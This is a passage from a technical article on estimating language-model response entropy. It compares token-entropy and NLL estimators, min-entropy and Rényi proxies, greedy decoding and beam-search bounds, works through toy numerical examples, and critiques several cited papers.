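Re and colleagues also give a remedy for the bad cases. Write $D = \hat H_{\text{NLL}} - \hat H_{\text{tok}}$ for the gap between the two estimates on the same responses. Its average is zero, because both are unbiased, so subtracting any fixed multiple of it leaves an unbiased estimator:

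$$\hat H_\alpha = \hat H_{\text{NLL}} - \alpha D, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat H_{\text{NLL}}, D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the sample average, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the token-entropy estimator. The token-entropy estimator is at least as good as the sample average exactly when the covariance is at least half of $\mathrm{Var}(D)$, or equivalently when $\alpha^*$ is at least one half. At $\alpha^*$ the variance is never higher than that of either estimator. In the five-response model $\alpha^*$ is 0, so the formula reduces to the sample average. In the toy model $\alpha^*$ is 1.70, and the one-sample variance drops from 0.135 to 0.083.

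However, $\alpha^*$ is unknown, and choosing it from the same few responses brings back some bias. The usual solution is cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and uses, for each part, a coefficient computed from the others. With only four samples per prompt, a trainer would probably have to fit one coefficient across many prompts. On the KL prompts where the token-by-token estimator had done worse than plain sampling, fitting the coefficient lowered the median variance ratio from 1.134 to 0.974.

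Further gains could come from a better choice of potential, the term in the paper's title. A potential assigns a number to every beginning of a response, as a running guess at the final NLL. The estimator starts from the guess for the empty text and adds the expected change in the guess at each position. If the guess is the NLL so far, this is the token-entropy estimator. The perfect guess is the NLL so far plus the average NLL of everything still to come. For the toy model that is 1.609 at the start, 1.147 after A and 2.303 after B. The expected change from the start is 0.6 × 1.147 + 0.4 × 2.303 − 1.609 = 0. It is also zero everywhere else, so any single response returns the exact entropy. Someone who could compute the perfect guess would already know the entropy. But the token-entropy estimator's guess includes nothing for the tokens still to come, and even a rough prediction of the remaining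 entropy could improve on it.

### Training on an estimate

Trainers who add an entropy bonus need the gradient of entropy as well as its value, and an unbiased estimate does not automatically have an unbiased gradient. Changing the model's parameters changes the score of each response, and it also changes which responses the model produces. Huang and colleagues derive both parts. Writing $\hat H_{\text{tok}}(y)$ for the sum of token entropies along one response,

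$$\nabla H = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat H_{\text{tok}}(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat H_{\text{tok}}(y)\big].$$

Software that treats the sampled responses as fixed and differentiates the token entropies computes only the second part. In the five-response model, entropy is already the highest that five responses allow, so the true gradient is zero. With respect to the probability of A, the first part is +1.386 and the second is −1.386. Maximising entropy with the second part alone would lower the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.5, where the first token's entropy is highest. Response entropy would fall to 1.386 nats, or four effective responses.

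Differentiating the sample average with the responses held fixed is no better. The gradient of the NLL averages to zero, so the update is pure noise. All the signal comes from the term that reweights responses by their score, which this method leaves out.

### The shortcut for long responses

The token-entropy estimator needs a full distribution at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and four bytes per number, each distribution takes 0.4 megabytes of memory, so storing them all for 50 responses of 1,000 tokens would take 20 gigabytes. *LLM Probability Concentration* gives this memory requirement as a reason to use the NLL instead of token entropies for long responses.

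The justification is a theorem about the gap between the two at each position,

$$Z_t = -\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - H(Y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Whatever the earlier text, $Z_t$ averages to zero over the next token. It follows that gaps at different positions are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each variance is at most $C$, the total over $N$ tokens has variance at most $NC$, and the gap per token has variance at most $C/N$. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

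$$P\!\left(\left|\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N} Z_t\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{C}{N\varepsilon^2},$$

which goes to zero as the response gets longer.

The guarantee is weak at realistic lengths. The proof bounds $C$ using the numerical precision of the model's probabilities. If log-probabilities can reach 32, $C$ is $64^2 = 4{,}096$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 tokens, the bound on the probability is then about 410, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Actual variances are far smaller, and the support for the shortcut is empirical. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread of the per-token NLL became small enough for practical use within roughly 20 tokens.

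Only the per-token averages converge, while the gap between the totals tends to grow with response length. If the variance of $Z_t$ is 1 at every position, the typical gap for a 200-token response is 0.07 nats per token but 14 nats in total. The NLL is still an unbiased estimate of total entropy, but it is noisier for longer responses.

The theorem also relates a response's NLL to the token entropies along that same response, not to the model's average over responses. If a model writes a predictable list half the time, at 0.2 nats per token, and a story the other half, at 1.0, then the NLL per token of one very long response will be near 0.2 or near 1.0, while the average over responses is 0.6. The paper's appendix recommends the NLL of a single typical response as an efficient estimate, but this estimate is accurate only if all the typical responses to a prompt are about equally predictable.

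The branching-factor estimator that comes out of this is a hybrid. For each of $M$ responses it takes

$$\mathcal{E}(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{|y|}\displaystyle\sum_{t} H(Y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) & \text{if } |y|<L,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{|y|}\log p(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

averages these, and takes the exponential. The result is the branching factor for one prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the figure for a task. *LLM Probability Concentration* uses 50 responses per prompt and recommends a threshold $L$ between 20 and 50 tokens.

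Choosing the formula by response length can itself bias the estimate, because length depends on the tokens drawn. The small model from the discussion of length stops at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes one fixed word and then stops. Its average per-token estimate is 0.278 nats using NLLs for both responses and 0.179 using token entropies for both. Using token entropies for the one-token response and the NLL for the two-token one gives only 0.080, because the estimate then leaves out the large NLL of the early stop but keeps the small NLL of the longer response. With a threshold of 20 to 50 tokens, the effect should be slight when nearly all responses are long. It could matter for prompts that a model sometimes refuses in one line and sometimes answers at length.

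### Do small samples underestimate entropy?

*LLM Probability Concentration* also claims that sampling systematically underestimates entropy, which seems to contradict everything above. In its experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, the estimate rose steadily as the number of samples went from 4 to 8, 16, 32 and 64. The paper attributes this to small samples missing the long tail of the distribution, and it advises reading its branching factors as lower bounds.

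Neither estimator, as defined here, can have this property. Each is an average of independent numbers with the same distribution, so its expected value is the same at 4 samples as at 64. Dividing each response's total by its length changes what is being estimated, but the expected value still doesn't depend on the number of samples. Taking the exponential produces a bias in the opposite direction, and that bias shrinks as the number of samples grows.

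The paper is also inconsistent about which quantity is at fault. In the main text, it is the average of $-\log p$ over sampled tokens, which is the NLL that the hybrid estimator uses for long responses. In the limitations section, it is the average of token entropies. The appendix that reports the experiment gives no formula.

Skewed samples are one possible explanation. Suppose 95% of responses have an NLL of 10 nats and 5% have an NLL of 60, for a mean of 12.5. A sample of four contains no rare responses 81% of the time, and its average is then 10. For a sample of 64, this happens only 4% of the time. A typical small sample therefore gives an estimate that is too low. Occasionally one includes a rare response and gives an estimate that is far too high (22.5 if one of the four is rare), so the average over many repetitions is still 12.5. A single run that kept adding samples would probably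 show a rising curve, but averaging over many independent runs would flatten it.

The paper's main experiments sample with top-$p$ at 0.9, which also lowers entropy. But this truncation changes the entropy being estimated by the same amount at every sample size, so it can't make the estimate rise from 4 samples to 64.

An estimate based on counting would produce such a rise. The plug-in estimator treats the observed frequencies of distinct responses as probabilities, so its estimate can never exceed $\log M$ for $M$ samples. Reasoned answers to MMLU questions run to many tokens, so hardly any two samples would match, and the estimate would be close to $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats with 4 samples and $\log 64 = 4.16$ with 64, whatever the model. The appendix's remark that small samples fail to cover the output space fits this kind of estimator better than it fits an average of NLLs, but we can't tell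 which explanation is right without the formula.

Anyone who sees such a curve can test it on the same data by splitting the 64 samples into 16 groups of four, estimating the entropy from each group, and averaging the 16 results. For both estimators in this section, the average always equals the 64-sample estimate exactly. If the average is lower, the software is computing something else, and comparing models with it requires the same number of samples from each.

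### Token entropy from a short list

When an interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, a natural approximation is to add up $-p\log p$ over the list and ignore the rest. This is always too low. If the unlisted tokens have total probability $r$, the missing part is

$$r\log\frac1r + r\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the unlisted tokens among themselves, somewhere between zero and the log of their number.

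A high correlation with the exact token entropy does not show that the approximation is good enough, because correlation ignores scale. An approximation that was always 70% of the exact value would have a correlation of exactly 1. A measured correlation of 0.999 would show that the list ranks positions almost perfectly, but not how much entropy it misses at each position.

The entropy missed by leaving tokens off the list is unlikely to cancel when a trainer compares two models, because preference training tends to reduce the probability of those tokens. Suppose a base model has a token entropy of 2.0 nats and leaves 5% of its probability off the list, spread evenly over 10,000 tokens. The listed tokens then contribute 1.39 nats. If the trained model has a token entropy of 0.5 nats and leaves 0.5% off the list, spread the same way, the listed tokens contribute 0.43 nats. The measured entropy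 therefore falls by 0.96 nats, although the true fall is 1.5 nats.

The bias is avoidable if the interface also returns the log-probability of the drawn token. At each position, the estimator sums $-p\log p$ over the list as before, and adds $-\log p$ for the drawn token if it is not on the list. An unlisted token is drawn with probability $p$ and then contributes $-\log p$, so the extra term equals the missing part on average, and the sum along the response is unbiased again. This combines the two estimators by computing the contribution of the likely tokens exactly and sampling that of the others.

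### Dividing a budget between prompts and samples

Most studies report average entropy over a set of prompts, and have to decide whether to sample many prompts once or fewer prompts several times. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, chosen at random from the kind of prompt that matters, and $m$ the number of responses to each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of true entropy between prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ the one-sample variance of the estimator within a prompt, averaged over prompts. The variance of the overall average is

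$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

If the total number of responses $nm$ is fixed, so is the second term, and only more prompts can reduce the first. One response per prompt is therefore best. Suppose entropy has a standard deviation of 20 nats across prompts, and single NLLs have a standard deviation of 10 nats within a prompt. The table gives standard errors in nats for 4,000 responses per model. The third column assumes that using exact token entropies halves the variance within prompts. The last column is for the change in entropy between two models, estimated from NLLs on the same prompts, when the true change has a standard deviation of 5 nats across prompts.

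| Prompts × samples | Sample average | Token entropy | Change between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 × 4 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 500 × 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 250 × 16 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.39 |

The choice of estimator barely affects the error in one model's average entropy, because most of that error comes from differences between prompts. The change in entropy between two models is easier to measure because those differences cancel, and using four samples per prompt then loses little precision.

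New prompts are not always free. If a prompt costs $c_p$ to obtain and process and each response costs $c_s$, the best number of responses per prompt is

$$m^* = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_s}}.$$

With the standard deviations above, the formula gives exactly two responses per prompt when a prompt uses 16 times as much of the budget as a response. Since the number of responses has to be whole, two are better than one whenever a prompt uses more than 8 times as much. If the prompts are a fixed benchmark and the claim is only about those prompts, the first term of the variance disappears and every equal split works equally well.

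However the responses are split across prompts, the standard error should be the standard deviation of the $n$ prompt averages divided by $\sqrt n$. Treating 1,000 × 4 responses as 4,000 independent observations would give 0.35 in this example instead of the correct 0.65.

Choosing individual prompts by their entropy, as Muldrew and colleagues did with eight samples each, is a different problem, because it needs a usable estimate for every single prompt. The correlation between the estimated and the true entropies is

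$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/m}}.$$

With the standard deviations above, the correlation between estimated and true entropy is 0.98 at eight samples, and the ranking is nearly right. If the prompts are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 nats between them, the correlation drops to 0.82 at eight samples and 0.45 at one. The better estimator does help in this case, because halving the variance within prompts raises 0.82 to 0.89, as much as doubling the number of samples would. A trainer can estimate both variances from the same eight samples per prompt. The average variance within prompts gives $\sigma_w^2$, and the variance of the prompt averages minus $\sigma_w^2/8$ gives $\sigma_b^2$. The trainer could then tell whether noisy estimates caused a disappointing result from entropy selection.

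## Using the single most likely response as a proxy

Using one response per prompt would require an eighth as much generation as the eight samples that Muldrew and colleagues drew. A single random response gives a noisy estimate, so the usual candidate is the most likely response, or the closest thing to it that a quick search finds. Computing its NLL takes one generation and gives the same result every time. But this NLL and response entropy are different quantities, and training can move them in opposite directions.

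### Min-entropy and the Rényi family

The NLL of the most probable response is the min-entropy:

$$H_\infty(x) = -\log \max_y\, p(y\mid x).$$

In the toy model, the most probable response is A1, with probability 0.4, so the min-entropy is 0.916 nats. The response entropy is 1.609.

Both quantities belong to a family of entropies that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For an order $k$, the Rényi entropy is

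$$H_k(x) = \frac{1}{1-k}\,\log \sum_y p(y\mid x)^k.$$

A higher order gives more weight to the likelier responses, so the value never rises as $k$ increases. As $k$ approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary response entropy, which information theorists call Shannon entropy. As $k$ grows without limit, only the most probable response matters. For the toy model:

| Order | Name | Nats | Exponential |
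|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Log of the number of possible responses | 1.792 | 6 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy (response entropy) | 1.609 | 5 |
| 2 | Collision entropy | 1.427 | 4.17 |
| ∞ | Min-entropy | 0.916 | 2.5 |

Collision entropy gets its name from the sum inside it, $\sum_y p(y\mid x)^2$, which is the probability that two independent responses are identical. The same sum is the average probability of a response drawn from the model:

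$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[p(y\mid x)\big].$$

A trainer can therefore estimate collision entropy by averaging the probabilities of a few sampled responses and taking the negative log. If four draws from the toy model are A1, A1, A2 and B2, the average probability is 0.275 and the estimate is 1.29 nats. Averaging the four NLLs instead gives 1.44 nats, an estimate of Shannon entropy. The average probability is unbiased, but taking its negative log biases the entropy estimate upward. With one sample, the two calculations are the same, so the collision estimate averages 1.609 nats, the Shannon entropy, instead of the true collision entropy of 1.427.

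This estimator works poorly on long responses. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens and samples each one from two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of the earlier tokens. Its response entropy is 32.5 nats, its collision entropy is 19.8 and its min-entropy is 10.5. A typical response contains about ten of the unlikely tokens. Responses with at most two of them contribute 88% of the sum for collision entropy, but only about one draw in 500 is such a response. Eight samples will nearly always include none of these responses, so the estimate will be much too high.

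### How loose the lower bound can be

The most likely response has the lowest NLL, $H_\infty$. Response entropy is an average of the NLLs of all possible responses, so it is at least $H_\infty$. The two are equal only when all possible responses are equally likely.

The gap between them depends on how the model spreads the rest of its probability. Write $p$ for the probability of the top response and $H_{\text{rest}}$ for the entropy of the others among themselves. The chain rule gives

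$$H = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}.$$

If the top response has probability 0.5 and two others share the remainder equally, the entropy is 1.04 nats. If 1,000 others share it, the entropy is 4.15 nats. The effective number of responses rises from 2.8 to 63, but the min-entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases.

Collision entropy also differs little between the two cases, at 0.98 nats for the first and 1.39 for the second. It cannot exceed twice the min-entropy, because the sum of squared probabilities includes the square of the top probability, while Shannon entropy has no such limit.

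### Greedy decoding can miss the most likely response

There are too many possible responses to search for the most probable one, so people usually use the greedy response instead, which takes the most probable token at every step. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the greedy response as an approximation to the NLL of the most likely response.

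The approximation fails when the more likely first token has its probability spread over more continuations. Suppose a model starts with A (probability 0.55) or B (0.45). After A there are ten equally likely continuations, and after B there is one. Greedy decoding picks A and then any of the ten, which gives a response with probability 0.055 and an NLL of 2.90 nats. The most likely response starts with B and has an NLL of 0.80 nats. The greedy NLL is higher than the response entropy of 1.95 nats, so it is not a lower bound on the entropy.

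The greedy NLL is never below the min-entropy, but it can be above or below the response entropy. If the greedy response has a probability above 0.5, no other response can be more likely, so its NLL equals the min-entropy. At lower probabilities, a weaker guarantee still holds. If the trainer knows the probability $p$ of any response, the response entropy is at least $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. In the example above, this bound is only 0.21 nats.

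Measuring how often an approximate search misses the most likely output requires an exact search for comparison. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, ran one on small models for translation and grammar correction. Adding a token never raises the probability of a partial output, so once the search has found one complete output, it can discard every partial output that is already less probable. The search needed no more than 1,000 passes through the model for about half of the translation sentences, but around 100,000 for some.

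Stahlberg and colleagues compared the results with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step instead of one. Even with 500 partial outputs, beam search missed the most likely translation for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. In grammar correction, it always found the most likely output when it kept more than 10 partial outputs. They attribute the difference to a sentence having many good translations but few good corrections. The grammar model put about 40% of its probability on the most likely output on average, and the translation models put far less. Greedy decoding also missed the most likely output more often for longer sentences. These were specialised models with 121 million parameters, but chat responses are usually longer and more open-ended than translations, so greedy decoding probably often misses the most likely response in chat too.

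Finding the true most likely response may not help anyway, because each extra token lowers a response's probability, which favors short responses. Suppose a chat model gives a stock one-line refusal with probability 0.001 and otherwise writes long answers, the most likely of which has an NLL of 40 nats. The refusal is then the most likely response, with an NLL of 6.9 nats. If training raises its probability to 0.01, the min-entropy falls by 2.3 nats, even though the other 99% of responses are as varied as before. Greedy decoding would probably skip the refusal and return a long answer, whose NLL is at least informative about the long answers.

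### The token-wise maximum along a fixed response

A trainer can also run the model over an existing text, such as the chosen response in a preference pair. At each position, the trainer records the probability of the most probable next token, whether or not the text uses that token, and then sums the negative logs of these probabilities. This token-wise maximum resembles the greedy NLL, but the two are equal only if the text is the greedy response.

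Along B1 in the toy model, the most probable first token is A, at 0.6. After B, each of the four continuations has probability 0.25. Adding the NLL of A to the NLL of one continuation gives 0.511 + 1.386 = 1.897 nats. This is above the response entropy, and it is not the NLL of any response the model can give, because no response contains both A and the text that follows B.

For responses drawn at random from the model, the average of this quantity is a lower bound on response entropy, because minus the log of the largest next-token probability never exceeds the token entropy. In the toy model, the average is 0.6 × 0.916 + 0.4 × 1.897 = 1.31 nats. For texts from a dataset, the average can exceed the response entropy. If training cut the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.01, the token-wise maximum along B1 would still be 1.40 nats, mostly from what follows B, which the model would almost never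 choose, while the response entropy would be 0.70 nats.

The difference between tokens and responses also affects how to read claims about the "squeezing effect", which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) links to training updates that push probabilities down. *MaPPO* (2025) describes DPO as lowering the probability of every response except the most confident one, but the paper's formula appears to take the maximum over single tokens.

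### The argument for a single greedy response

Aichberger and colleagues argue in detail for using one response. They start from scoring rules, which penalise a probability forecast according to the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the NLL of the outcome, and its average over the model's own responses is the response entropy. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most likely response and 1 otherwise. Its average is $1-\max_y p(y\mid x)$, or 0.6 for the toy model. This average ranks prompts in the same order as min-entropy, which they approximate with the greedy NLL.

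The zero-one rule gives two forecasts the same penalty if they have the same top response, however differently they spread the rest of their probability. Aichberger and colleagues therefore present greedy NLL as an alternative to entropy, not an estimate of it. Using greedy NLL to measure lost diversity requires separate evidence that it tracks entropy.

Their theoretical argument compares how many samples each quantity needs. They estimate entropy with a sample average, reweighted if the samples come from a different distribution, and min-entropy with the lowest NLL among the samples. Let $R$ be the difference between the largest and smallest log-probability of any response, and $C$ the largest ratio of a response's probability under the model to its probability under the sampler. Let $Q_\varepsilon$ be the chance that one draw lands within $\varepsilon$ nats of the most likely response.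 The error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{R^2C^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\quad\text{(entropy)},\qquad N \ge \frac{1}{Q_\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\quad\text{(min-entropy)}.$$

The entropy bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded quantities. The min-entropy bound comes from the chance that all $N$ draws miss, $(1-Q_\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-NQ_\varepsilon}$. For the toy model, with an error of 0.1 nats and 95% confidence, the bounds are 355 samples for entropy and 8 for min-entropy.

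Aichberger and colleagues cite the factor $C^2$ as one reason entropy is harder to estimate. The factor arises only from reweighting, for instance when the software samples responses at a low temperature but the trainer wants the entropy at temperature 1. Sampling from the model itself makes $C$ equal to 1, so the factor has no effect.

With reweighting, the bound can fail. If a model has two equally likely responses, $R$ is zero, so the bound implies that any single sample is enough. But a sampler that picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 gives a reweighted estimate of either 0.39 or 3.47 nats, when the true entropy is 0.69. The proof does not account for small weights, which bring a term closer to zero, outside the assumed range. Replacing $R$ with the largest NLL fixes the bound.

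The factor $R^2$ remains, but for long responses it mostly shows that the bound is loose. In the 100-token model, $R$ is 220 nats, and the bound for an error of one nat at 95% confidence is about 89,000 samples. The NLL of a random response has a standard deviation of only 6.6 nats, so about 170 samples are enough. Min-entropy is harder to estimate from random samples here, because the top response has a probability of 0.000027 and finding it takes about 113,000 draws.

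Sampling at temperature 0.5 reduces the 113,000 draws to 11, and greedy decoding finds the top response immediately. The advantage of min-entropy therefore depends on a good way to search for likely responses. The theorem covers the best of $N$ random draws, so its guarantee does not apply to greedy decoding.

Aichberger and colleagues tested greedy decoding on 2,000 artificial models with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and responses of exactly four tokens, so that they could compute both entropies exactly over all 160,000 responses. At each step, two tokens together had about 85% of the probability on average. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true min-entropy. Entropy estimates from a few samples varied widely, and more so at lower sampling temperatures. In further tests with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and responses of two to four tokens, greedy decoding found the most likely response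 in every setting but one, where finding it required a beam search that kept two partial responses.

The simulation compares each estimator with its own target, so it does not show how well greedy NLL tracks entropy. It also favors greedy decoding. Every partial response is followed by the same sort of next-token distribution, so a likely token rarely leads to a much less predictable continuation than an unlikely one does. Greedy decoding failed in the example with A and B because the likely token did lead to a much less predictable continuation.

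### Predicting wrong answers

In their main experiment, Aichberger and colleagues tested whether uncertainty predicts errors. They used three question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, which collects questions from Google searches, and SVAMP, which contains elementary mathematics problems. They ran six models: the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion, and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. The models answered in either short phrases or full sentences. The researchers used a word-overlap score or a Llama-3.1 judge to determine whether the greedy answer was correct.

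The study measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. Greedy NLL used one response, while predictive entropy (the sample-average estimator) and discrete semantic entropy each used ten. Discrete semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and uses only the share in each group. The first row below gives the study's overall averages, and the other rows average its results by group.

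| Results | Greedy NLL | Predictive entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.721 | 0.677 | 0.707 |
| Pretrained models | 0.730 | 0.682 | 0.708 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.711 | 0.673 | 0.707 |
| Short phrases | 0.773 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| Full sentences | 0.617 | 0.563 | 0.606 |

Greedy NLL had the best score in 13 of the 18 comparisons, and its overall lead is statistically significant. For preference training, the difference between pretrained and instruction-tuned models matters more than the overall lead. Greedy NLL leads discrete semantic entropy by 0.023 on pretrained models but by only 0.004 on instruction-tuned ones. On full sentences from the larger instruction-tuned Llama, it scored 0.562, below discrete semantic entropy's 0.600.

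Dividing the greedy NLL by length made it worse in all 18 comparisons. For full sentences from the smaller pretrained Llama, the score fell from 0.649 to 0.532. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that a few improbable tokens carry most of the information about an error, and that averaging them with many predictable tokens dilutes that information. Searching harder for the most likely response had little effect. On TriviaQA, beam search improved slightly on greedy decoding. Across all datasets, a search that kept five partial responses scored 0.709 on average, though this also changed which answers were graded.

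These results are good evidence that greedy NLL predicts errors, but they don't show that it estimates entropy accurately. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so dividing every score by three would leave it unchanged. Even the exact entropy would be a poor predictor of errors when a model is confidently wrong, because entropy is then low, or when it words one correct answer in many ways, because entropy is then high.

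The test also favours greedy NLL because greedy NLL is computed from the same response that is checked for correctness, while predictive entropy averages over other responses, some with different answers. Aichberger and colleagues also chose the sampling temperature for each dataset from 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, using the value that gave the best error prediction on held-out questions. The predictive entropy in the comparison may therefore not be the model's entropy at temperature 1.

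### When the proxy and the entropy disagree

Suppose a model gives one response with probability 0.5 and two others with probability 0.25 each. After training, the first response has probability 0.6, and 100 others share the remaining 0.4 equally.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Collision entropy (nats) | 0.981 | 1.017 |
| Response entropy (nats) | 1.040 | 2.515 |
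| Effective number of responses | 2.8 | 12.4 |

The greedy response is the most likely one in both models, so greedy NLL equals the min-entropy. Greedy NLL falls, so a trainer who relied on it would conclude that the model had lost variety, even though the effective number of responses had more than quadrupled. Preference training could plausibly have this effect. If the two alternatives are rejected responses in the data, training may move some of their probability to the top response and the rest to many responses that never occur in the data, whose probabilities the DPO loss does not directly control.

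The proxy can be inaccurate even when the top probability is close to 1. If a model gives a fixed reply 99% of the time and otherwise samples a long reply from a distribution with an entropy of 200 nats, its min-entropy is 0.01 nats but its response entropy is 2.06 nats, nearly all of which comes from the long replies.

The proxy is accurate when the top response has nearly all the probability and there are few alternatives. If the top response has probability 0.99 and at most 1,000 others are possible, the response entropy must be between 0.056 and 0.125 nats. Yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice letters easily stay within this limit on alternatives if the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

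The direction of change is also reliable if training only sharpens or flattens the distribution over responses by raising every response probability to the same power and rescaling. Min-entropy, collision entropy and response entropy then all move in the same direction. Preference training usually changes which responses are likely as well, so a trainer can't assume that the three will move together.

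True min-entropy is also a lower bound on response entropy, so a min-entropy of 20 nats shows that the model has not collapsed onto a few responses. A low min-entropy does not show that it has collapsed. A high greedy NLL does not guarantee high response entropy, as with A and B.

A trainer who wants to use greedy NLL on a large set of prompts can check it on a few hundred of them. The trainer draws several responses to each of these prompts from the model before and after training, estimates the change in entropy, and compares it with the change in greedy NLL. Comparing changes rather than levels is important because prompts that call for long answers tend to have both high entropy and high greedy NLL, so the levels could correlate strongly across prompts even if the changes did not correlate at all.

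## Using a set of high-probability responses

A trainer who finds the ten or hundred most likely responses knows the exact probability of each, and therefore the total probability of all the others. This can be enough to estimate the entropy accurately for short answers, but when responses are long, the set has almost none of the total probability, so the trainer has to combine the search with random sampling.

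### Beam search

Beam search builds a set of $k$ likely responses one token at a time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, describe it as a loop of three steps. At each position, the software

1. computes the next-token distribution for each of the $k$ partial responses it has kept,
2. extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary, adding the new token's log-probability to a running total, and
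3. keeps the $k$ extensions with the highest totals and drops the others.

A finished response keeps its place only while its total stays among the $k$ highest. With $k=1$, this is greedy decoding.

In the toy model with $k=2$, the search first keeps A (0.6) and B (0.4). The two most probable of their six extensions are A1 (0.4) and A2 (0.2). Only the end marker is left to add, so the search returns A1 and A2. The search needs up to $k$ passes through the model per position, about as many as drawing $k$ random responses.

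### Bounds on the entropy

Call the found set $S$, its total probability (the coverage) $m$, and the remaining probability $r = 1-m$. The set's contribution to the entropy is exact:

$$C_S = -\sum_{y\in S} p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x).$$

For A1 and A2 this is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.688 nats. The other responses contribute $r\log\frac1r + r\,H_{\text{rest}}$, where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is their entropy among themselves. Since $H_{\text{rest}}$ can't be negative,

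$$H \ge C_S + r\log\frac1r,$$

which is 0.688 + 0.367 = 1.055 nats for the toy model. The true entropy is 1.609.

A trainer who knows that the set contains the true top $k$ can do better. No other response is then more probable than the least probable member of the set, whose probability is $p_k$. Every other NLL is at least $-\log p_k$, so

$$H \ge C_S + r\log\frac{1}{p_k}.$$

The toy model has $p_k = 0.2$, which raises the lower bound to 0.688 + 0.4 × 1.609 = 1.332 nats.

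An upper bound needs the number $N$ of remaining responses, because $H_{\text{rest}}$ is largest, at $\log N$, when they are all equally likely:

$$H \le C_S + r\log\frac{N}{r}.$$

The toy model has four other responses, so the bound is 0.688 + 0.4 × log 10 = 1.609 nats. It equals the true entropy because those four are equally likely.

The lower bound with $p_k$ can fail if the search missed a likely response. In the earlier example with A (0.55) and B (0.45), greedy decoding returns a response with probability 0.055, although B leads to one with probability 0.45. Treating the greedy response as the most likely one would give a "lower bound" of 2.90 nats, which is above the actual entropy of 1.95 nats.

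A trainer can avoid this by recording $d$, the highest probability among the partial and complete responses that the search drops. Adding tokens to a partial response never raises its probability, so no response outside the set can be more probable than $d$, and $C_S + r\log\frac1d$ is a valid lower bound. In the example, greedy decoding drops B at 0.45, and the bound is 0.91 nats. In the toy model, $d$ is 0.1. This is below 0.2, the lower of the probabilities of A1 and A2, which proves that they are the true top two. It also raises the lower bound to 1.609 nats, the exact entropy.

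The upper bound is of little use for free text. If there are $N = 10^{500}$ possible strings of 100 tokens and the set covers 99% of the probability, the other 1% can still contribute as much as 11.6 nats to the entropy. Without a limit on length, there is no upper bound. The bound is much tighter for a multiple-choice question where the model can only answer with one of four letters. If one letter has 99% of the probability, the other three contribute at most 0.057 nats.

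### Renormalised entropy

It is tempting to ignore the remaining responses, divide the found probabilities by $m$ so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy of the result:

$$H_S = \frac{C_S}{m} + \log m.$$

Renormalising gives A1 and A2 probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, with an entropy of 0.637 nats. This is well below 1.055 nats, the weakest of the lower bounds above, which uses the same two responses' probabilities before renormalisation. The renormalised entropy of $k$ responses also can't exceed $\log k$, so a beam of 10 never gives more than 2.30 nats, however varied the model's responses are.

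If the set is exactly the $k$ most likely responses, its renormalised entropy is a lower bound on the full response entropy. Renormalising moves the probability of all other responses onto these $k$, so for any $j$, the $j$ most likely responses have at least as large a total probability as before. A distribution that is more concentrated in this sense never has higher entropy.

The guarantee does not extend to other sets, because leaving out a very likely response can make the renormalised distribution more even than the full one. This can happen when a search program ranks finished responses by log-probability per token, as many do to avoid favouring short outputs. Suppose a model gives a two-token refusal with probability 0.9 and ten different 100-token answers with probability 0.01 each. The negative log-probability per token is 0.053 for the refusal and 0.046 for each answer, so a search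 that keeps the top ten responses keeps the ten answers and drops the refusal. The renormalised entropy of the answers is $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats, while the model's response entropy is only 0.56.

### How much of the probability a beam can cover

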